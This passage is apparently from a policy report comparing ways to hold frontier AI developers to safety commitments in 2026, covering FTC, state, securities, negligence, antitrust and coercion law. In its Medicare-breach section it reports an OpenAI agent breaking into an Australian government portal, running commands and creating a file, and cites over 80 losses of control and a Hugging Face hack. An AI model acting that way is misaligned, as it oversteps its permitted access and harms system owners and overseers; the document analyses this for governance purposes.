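The FTC has enforced a voluntary promise of this kind before. Google had certified that it followed Safe Harbor, a voluntary Commerce Department program for companies that moved personal data from the European Union to the United States. Members had to certify each year that they followed its privacy principles.

In 2010 Google used information from Gmail accounts to launch Buzz, a social network. The FTC charged that Google's claim to follow Safe Harbor was false, because the company had not given users notice and a choice before using their information for a new purpose. Google settled in 2011 without admitting a violation. It agreed to set up a privacy programme and have independent auditors check the programme every two years for 20 years.

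Like the White House commitments, Safe Harbor was voluntary and had government backing. But Safe Harbor set out principles that the FTC could compare with Google's conduct, while the accord mostly leaves each company to define its own controls.

Google paid no fine over Buzz. A first deception case usually brings no civil penalty, although the FTC can seek one if a company knew its conduct was deceptive and the agency had already condemned such conduct in a written decision. A second offence is more likely to bring a penalty. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million after the FTC said it had broken the Buzz settlement by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The agency also noted that Google had advertised its membership of an industry group with a code of conduct.

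The Buzz settlement may also matter for the accord, because it bars Google from misrepresenting its compliance with Safe Harbor or "other privacy, security, or compliance programs". FTC orders of this kind normally last 20 years, which would take this one to 2031. If a court decided that the clause covered the accord, Google could owe a penalty for its first false statement about it. A signatory with no such order against it would usually get what amounts to a warning first. Nobody appears to have tested this reading of the clause.

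### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

On 30 September 2026, the day after six companies signed the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The inquiry had begun that summer, before the accord, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

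The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent formal demands for documents to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an unnamed source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other, unnamed AI companies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

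Press descriptions of the FTC's demands do not mention commitments to the government. The request for marketing materials could still cover some of those commitments, since a company may have used its White House promises to reassure customers. The demands help the FTC decide whether to sue and are not accusations. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

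Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, was previously wary of such cases. As a commissioner he opposed a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency cancelled the settlement under his leadership. By September 2026 he was arguing that companies are responsible for what their AI agents do, just as people are for their tools. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion piece by Zweifel-Keegan published by IAPP, describes this change and concludes that the FTC can enforce the accord. It does not explain how the agency would overcome the problem of who the promise was made to.

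The FTC's recent guidance focuses on what companies tell consumers. In a proposed policy statement summarised by Holland & Knight (2026), the agency warned that AI companies may deceive people if they distort a system's answers to serve undisclosed aims. This reasoning would apply more readily to a company that secretly changed its model's answers than to one that skipped a safety audit.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, said to treat reports of the investigation "with a huge grain of salt". She said Ferguson had made plain that Trump alone decides what the agency does, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Khan is a critic of the administration, but Ferguson's two roles could conflict, because he also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which set the accord's deadlines with the companies. He might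 be reluctant to sue a signatory the president had just praised, or quick to pursue one that had annoyed him. Anthropic told prospective investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny to continue.

### State consumer law

According to Kelley Drye, states have nearly the same powers against deception as the FTC. Their attorneys general do not work for the president. On the day the FTC sent its first demands, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That case concerns what OpenAI told its users, not what it promised the White House.

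California's law may be the most useful, since five of the accord's six signatories have their headquarters there. The state's highest court ruled in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) that Nike's statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, even though many appeared in press releases and letters. A court could treat a company's public statements about the accord the same way. California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation without an earlier order, and the total could be large if a false claim reached many customers.

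Customers have a harder time enforcing these promises. Since 2004, private plaintiffs using California's main consumer law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the deception. That is hard to show for a safety promise, since few people choose a chatbot because its developer has a board committee on safety.

### Statements to investors

Investors care about safety promises when breaking one could lead to lawsuits or a shutdown. To win a fraud case, they have to show that the company made a false statement of fact and didn't just express good intentions. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected claims based on a health insurer's general statements about integrity and legal compliance, because no reasonable investor would have relied on those statements.

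More specific safety claims can lead to costly lawsuits. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people. Investors sued, alleging that the company had lied about its safety record. A judge allowed the case to go ahead in 2012, and Massey's new owner later settled for $265 million.

The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Buyers who sue over a false statement in the registration document do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors in October 2026, so it had a strong reason to describe its commitments accurately. Curi reports that Anthropic warned them the FTC inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Such warnings also protect a company, because investors cannot easily complain about a risk they knew of when they bought the shares.

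### Negligence

A person harmed by an AI model could sue its developer for negligence whether or not the company had signed anything. But a signed promise could help the plaintiff, because it is evidence that the company knew about a precaution and thought it practical. Six signatures also suggest that the leading firms regarded the precaution as normal.

Courts consider what an industry usually does, but they do not have to accept it as good enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because neither had a working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court held these owners responsible because radios were cheap and plainly useful. An AI developer therefore could not defend itself just by showing that its rivals also did little testing. Keeping the accord would help its defence but would not guarantee success.

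The largest obstacle is causation. Suppose a company promised to test whether its model could help people make biological weapons but skipped the test, and someone then used the model in an attack. The victims would have to show that the test would probably have revealed the danger and that the company would have acted on it. They might also have to show that the attacker could not have got the same help elsewhere. In many states, negligence law also offers little compensation to people who lost only money, which would exclude much of the damage from a cyberattack.

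If courts rely heavily on signed promises, companies may respond by signing only vague ones. Courts therefore have a reason to treat a promise as evidence of reasonable care and not as the standard itself.

### Why a political pledge is usually not a contract

A contract normally requires each side to give or promise something, but at the September lunch the companies promised to set up controls and the government promised nothing in return. The terms are also vague, and Trump's phrase "morally binding" suggests that neither side expected to end up in court. Even if the accord were a contract, members of the public could rarely enforce it, because courts generally assume that a deal with the government does not give every citizen a right to sue.

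A promise can sometimes be legally binding even if nothing was given in return, if someone reasonably relied on it and lost out as a result. A hospital might claim, for instance, that it bought a system because the developer had promised outside audits. It would have a better claim if the promise were in its own purchase agreement.

Anthropic's commitments of June 2026 come closer to an exchange, because they helped the company get its models back. But if Anthropic broke them, the Commerce Department would be more likely to impose a new licence requirement than to sue for breach of contract. A purchasing contract would be easier to enforce, because an agency that buys AI services could require an annual audit and stop paying if the company failed to provide one.

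### The antitrust suit over slowing down

Companies also take a legal risk when they make promises together. On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions.

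The antitrust case rests largely on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed it. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged offence as "publicly agreeing" to a slowdown.

Under the Sherman Act, the subscribers who sued have to prove an agreement that unreasonably restrains competition. Rivals can reach one without signing anything, and public statements can be evidence of it. But in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself to start a case. Altman, Musk and Hassabis may have supported an idea without committing their companies to anything. The subscribers also have to show that they lost something, which will be difficult unless the companies delayed a product because of an agreement.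 No court appears to have ruled on the claim.

If the companies agreed to slow down, safety would be a weak antitrust defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An agreement on common safety tests would be easier to defend than an agreement on a release date, because the companies could still compete on everything else.

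Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Antitrust law largely protects such joint requests, but it does not protect a private agreement just because officials encouraged it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval did not give the companies immunity, because Congress had set out a formal way to obtain it.

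The accord is less vulnerable to such a suit, because each company promised to control its own models and none promised to slow down. The regular meetings on safety standards are more vulnerable, particularly if the six companies choose tests that smaller rivals cannot afford.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think the companies needed to wait for an exemption or legislation to start safety work. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits.

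Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since companies that may legally discuss delaying their models could use the same meeting to protect their profits. But Amodei's concern is also real. If one developer discovers that a training method makes models deceptive, it should tell its rivals quickly, but a cautious lawyer might advise against it. An exemption limited to sharing information about dangers would permit such warnings without letting companies agree on release dates.

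A waiver from the administration would give only partial protection. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but they cannot stop private plaintiffs from suing, and those plaintiffs receive three times their losses if they win. For protection against those suits, the companies would need a new statute or an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which requires public notices and transcripts.

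### When official pressure becomes coercion

Officials may urge a company to do something, but the First Amendment limits their use of threats. The leading recent case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the state's AI oversight office. The NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that she pressed insurers to stop doing business with it and offered one of them leniency on unrelated violations if it complied.

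The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if the allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. An official may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it with government action to punish or suppress someone else's speech. To tell the difference, courts look at the official's wording and power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The ruling only allowed the NRA to continue its case. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from paying damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

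Two rulings in 2026 also went against federal officials, according to Techdirt, a technology blog that is strongly critical of the administration. One court found that Pam Bondi, then the Attorney General, had violated the First Amendment by demanding that platforms remove content she disliked. The other found that an FTC investigation of a transgender health nonprofit was unconstitutional. An AI company could cite the second ruling to resist the FTC's demands if it had evidence that the agency was punishing it for its opinions. Ferguson could reply that the companies had disclosed hacking by their models, which is an ordinary reason to investigate.

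The closest ruling on an AI company came from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government then designated it a supply chain risk and told agencies to stop using its products. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked these measures, finding that Anthropic was likely to prove the government had retaliated against it for speaking publicly about the dispute. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another statute while it considered the case.

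These rulings do not settle whether the White House could lawfully press OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. Some of the signs of coercion in *Vullo* were present, because the government had real power over OpenAI and had just used such power against Anthropic. But officials gave security as their reason, and nobody has shown that they threatened OpenAI or wanted to suppress a point of view. Courts have also not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. If it does not, *Vullo* offers a developer little protection, and the developer would have to argue under some other law that officials had exceeded their powers. No court had to decide, because OpenAI complied.

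## How the cases compare

The table compares the main cases. Times run from the first known step to the final text, unless the cell gives another starting point.

| Case | Who took part | What was published | Who is bound | How precise the duty is | Who enforces it | Time to make | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | Biden White House; 16 companies in the end | Full text | Nobody, in law | Names tasks, rarely amounts | Nobody | About 11 weeks | A company drops them, or regulation replaces them |
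| Biden's reporting order, 2023 | The president, using a 1950 statute | Full text | Developers above a computing threshold | High | Commerce Department | Three months after the commitments | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| White House events, 2025 | Trump, officials, executives | Transcripts of the public parts | Nobody | Spending figures, some undated | Nobody | One day each | Companies change their plans |
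| AI Action Plan, 2025 | White House advisers; about 10,000 commenters | Plan and comments | Nobody, in law | Tasks for agencies, no deadlines on risk | Nobody directly | Six months | A new plan, or neglect |
| H200 export rule, 2026 | Trump, Commerce Department, Nvidia | Full text, without public comment | Exporters | High | Commerce Department, prosecutors | About five weeks from announcement | The department rewrites it |
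| Directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Mainly Anthropic's account | Anthropic | Clear restriction, unclear reasons | Commerce Department | Three days from the models' release | The department withdrew it after 18 days |
| Testing framework, August 2026 | Security agencies, several developers | The order behind it, not the framework | Nobody, in law | Unknown; the threshold is classified | Nobody | Two months from the order | The president or the companies abandon it |
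| 2026 accord | Trump, six companies | Full text | Nobody, in law | Low; first dates added in December | Nobody directly | Reportedly five days | A company leaves |
| California's SB 53 | Legislators, governor, experts, lobbyists | Drafts, analyses, votes | Frontier developers, mostly the largest | High on deadlines, low on safety standards | State Attorney General | Nearly nine months | Repeal, federal law or a court ruling |
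| New York's RAISE Act | Legislators, governor | Drafts and final text | Much the same companies | Similar, with faster reports | Attorney General, new state office | Nine months from first passage to final text | Repeal, federal law or a court ruling |
| EU AI Act | EU institutions and member states | Full text and a code of practice | Providers of models in the EU | A duty to reduce risk, with details in the code | European Commission | About three years | EU legislators amend or repeal it |
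| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | House members of both parties | Bill text | Nobody yet | High on deadlines, loose on acceptable risk | Commerce Department, state attorneys general | Unfinished | Lapses in January 2027 unless passed |

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that reports statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

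The direct harm was small. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the data consisted of aggregated statistics and the agent had not reached any individual's medical records, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). But the agent had run instructions on a government server without a password, read parts of the server's program files and created a small test file on it. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) adds that OpenAI was still training the model, which was for internal use and lacked the safeguards of the company's public products.

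OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

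Almost eight of the twelve weeks between the breach and the email had passed before OpenAI wrote the incident down. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened only the last four weeks, and OpenAI would have needed better monitoring to shorten the earlier delay.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises the company's explanation, OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account and now thinks it should have shared early findings sooner.

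The next table applies five instruments to the breach as if each had covered OpenAI at the time. The deadlines assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August.

| Instrument | Status on 12 August | Does the breach fit its terms? | Who would receive a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 accord | Not yet signed | Yes | OpenAI's own board committee | None |
| Testing framework | Completed nine days earlier | Probably not | Nobody, as far as is known | None |
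| SB 53 | In force | Almost certainly not | California's Office of Emergency Services | 27 August |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force | Doubtful | The EU's AI Office | 17 August for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A bill | Probably, as a loss of control | The federal government | 15 August |

The accord fits best because its clause on models that access technical systems "in unintended ways" describes the breach almost exactly. OpenAI's directors would hear of the problem, but the accord would not require the company to tell any government.

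The testing framework provides for tests shortly before release, but OpenAI's agent did its damage earlier, during training. If OpenAI had submitted the model sooner, testers might have noticed how good it was at breaking into websites. That would not have stopped OpenAI from running it with too little supervision.

SB 53 does not cover the breach, for much the same reasons it did not cover the Hugging Face hack. Nobody was hurt and the direct harm was small, so the only category that could apply is the one for models that deceive their developers. There is no public evidence that this agent deceived OpenAI about the portal. OpenAI was slow to notice, but that is not evidence of deception, because the company could have missed the breach even if the agent hid nothing.

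A report to California might not have reached Canberra anyway. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) allows state officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. The stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 had a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A faster report to the same office would have had the same limitation.

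The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its definition covers deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law, none of which clearly happened here. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches and allows five days for a first report. The act also excludes research and development on models that are not yet on the market, so a regulator would first have to establish that an agent loose on the live internet was no longer just research.

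Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control within 72 hours. But the bill and SB 53 both apply only above a computing threshold, and this model's size is not public.

None of the five appears to require a developer whose model has entered a computer system to warn the system's owner. That duty would have been the most useful one for Australia, and the easiest to write into a law or a promise.

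In November 2026 California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents, using the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also mentions attacks on foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". If that refers to the Medicare portal, it sounds much worse than what Marles described. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, but these laws, which are much older than SB 53, may cover incidents that SB 53 did not.

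### The arguments for executive engagement

Speed is the usual argument for dealing with companies directly. The accord reportedly took five days, while SB 53 took almost nine months from its introduction in January 2025. But the accord's first duties are not due until 31 December, 93 days after the signing. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models even faster, using a binding order under a statute. Lawyers doubt that the statute authorized the order, so some of that speed may have come from ignoring the statute's limits, though a clearer power granted in advance would be just as fast.

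Officials can also discuss classified threats and unreleased models in private, which they can't do at a public hearing. The National Security Agency's hacking benchmark depends on such private discussions. But in a private meeting, officials learn only what an executive knows and chooses to raise. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Marles met Sam Altman in September, before the Australian public knew of the breach, and said Altman did not mention it. It is not known whether Altman knew about it.

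Legal compulsion does not guarantee answers either. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the start of October, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state complains that it got little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. But the Attorney General's office did obtain the figure of more than 80 losses of control, and no White House meeting is known to have produced anything comparable.

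The Medicare breach supports the argument for flexibility, since one loose phrase in the accord covers what four careful definitions in SB 53 leave out. Some of that advantage is due to timing, because the accord's drafters had read about models escaping over the summer, while California's legislators had finished a year earlier. Loose terms also create uncertainty for companies. When officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the company had no published criteria for when it could lift the limits.

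### The arguments for legislation

Biden's reporting order lasted less than fifteen months. SB 53 has survived an executive order aimed at state AI laws, which is good evidence that it is durable. But federal law can preempt SB 53, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A future administration could therefore weaken it through the terms of federal contracts, without a vote in Congress.

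Durable laws also keep their drafters' mistakes in place. SB 53's definition of an incident had not changed by early December, more than three months after OpenAI itself had asked for a stronger law.

A statute should also treat similar companies alike, but a loosely written one can produce the same unequal treatment as consulting only invited companies. In June 2026 the federal government restricted Anthropic by order and OpenAI by request, and is not known to have restricted their rivals. The order to Anthropic rested on a statute that let the Commerce Department regulate exports through letters to individual companies.

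The comparison on transparency is also mixed. SB 53 opens with 16 findings that explain why legislators thought it necessary, and anyone can dispute them. The White House has published no such explanation for the details of its testing framework. But Mascellino reported that Trump posted the whole accord online, including the signatures. SB 53, by contrast, exempts incident reports from public records requests.

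Penalties are the clearest legal difference between a statute and a promise, but SB 53's are very small. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, SB 53's maximum fine, about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, would be roughly $2 billion. The FRONTIER Act counts each day separately, so a company that told the US government as late as OpenAI told the Australian government would have been 26 days late and could owe about $26 million. Only the EU's fine is large enough to change a financial decision at a company of Anthropic's size.

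### Voluntary programmes in other industries

Other industries have made similar promises for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry set up a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' plants with other chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions each plant reported to the government. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox argued that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want a good reputation but don't want to do the work the programme requires.

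Companies that join a voluntary programme may differ from those that don't, so a simple comparison can mislead. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in their 2013 paper *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which followed plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

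The evidence on a government programme is more divided. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The companies reached the second target a year early. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in 1999 that participation had reduced emissions in the chemical industry, and that firms were more likely to join when they faced liability or expected regulation. But in 2007 Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna attributed the decline to a trend that began before the programme. It will be similarly hard to tell whether the accord's deadlines change what companies do, because a company that hires an auditor in December may have planned to do so anyway.

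*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, a 2010 paper by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examines when companies keep such promises. It covers American industrial sites that committed to policing themselves under an EPA scheme between 1993 and 2003. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, but less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions. The second result is a bad sign for Anthropic's commitments of June 2026, which it made while a federal order restricted its models. However, factories and AI developers differ in many ways, and that was only one case.

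Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits the institute with making the plants safer, because every company knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. Trump made much the same argument when he predicted that the accord's signatories would police each other. But the accord gives its signatories no right to inspect each other, while the nuclear institute sends inspectors into its members' plants and a federal regulator can shut a plant down. Rees describes how one company resisted the institute's criticism of its Peach Bottom plant for years, until the regulator closed the plant in 1987.

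Researchers could detect Responsible Care's failure only because a 1986 statute required plants to report their emissions. AI has no equivalent yet. SB 53's public reports are a start, but each company writes its own, so they are much harder to compare than chemical emissions measured in tonnes.

### Does engagement delay law or prepare it?

The text of SB 53 is some of the best evidence that voluntary practice can lead to law. The legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Voluntary practice had shown that frameworks were workable, and its gaps gave the legislature a reason to make them compulsory for the largest developers. The companies' own policies and the 2024 Seoul summit shaped those frameworks at least as much as the White House did, so SB 53 only partly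 supports the claim that the 2023 meetings helped lead to law.

There is also experimental evidence that voluntary commitments can delay legislation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz described voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. The experiments measured opinions about environmental regulation, not legislative votes, but they suggest that an accord signed by most leading AI developers could reduce demand for a law more than one company's promise would.

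Companies may make voluntary commitments to avoid legislation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argued that firms cut pollution early to head off rules. They found that pollution fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, and where regulation was presumably more likely. On this view, the threat of legislation is useful because it prompts companies to make commitments, but those commitments may be weaker than the laws they prevent.

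Events since September don't fully support either view. The Senate talks stalled around the day of the accord, but the senators were already divided. Basu thought the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to that summer's safety failures. In the following weeks, however, members of Congress produced stronger bills than before, and federal and state investigators continued their work. The accord may have made it easier for House leaders not to hold a vote, but even before the companies signed it, Speaker Mike Johnson wanted them to regulate themselves.

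Accidents seem to have done more to advance legislation than promises have. OpenAI asked for a tougher California law after its models hacked Hugging Face. The Medicare breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027, according to Information Age. The accord could still prove useful if the companies' audits go well and the companies share them, since legislators could then copy the methods.

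### The instrument and the government behind it

Some differences between the cases depend more on who was president than on the type of policy instrument. Biden and Trump both signed executive orders on frontier models, but Biden required reports while Trump asked for cooperation. Both administrations collected voluntary promises, but Biden's called them a first step towards binding rules. On the day of the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

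The government also largely decides whether a meeting covers risk and whether the public hears about it. The Trump White House could have published the topics of its private dinner in 2025, as the Biden White House did after its first meeting in 2023.

A government's general attitude is a poor guide to how it will use a particular power. The Trump administration opposed regulating AI, but it also took two of Anthropic's models offline, which was harsher than anything Biden did to a developer. It could do so because an existing statute arguably gave it the power. Without that statute, it would have had to ask Anthropic to withdraw the models.

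Whoever is in office, the choice between consultation and legislation affects other things, especially which companies are covered and how easily the policy can be ended. A new governor who disliked SB 53, for example, would need the legislature's help to repeal it.

But somebody still has to enforce a statute. Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, so one with no interest in AI could leave the law unused for years, although a successor could still enforce it. Legislators can reduce this dependence by giving several officials the power to act. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could enforce the federal requirements even if the Commerce Department chose not to.
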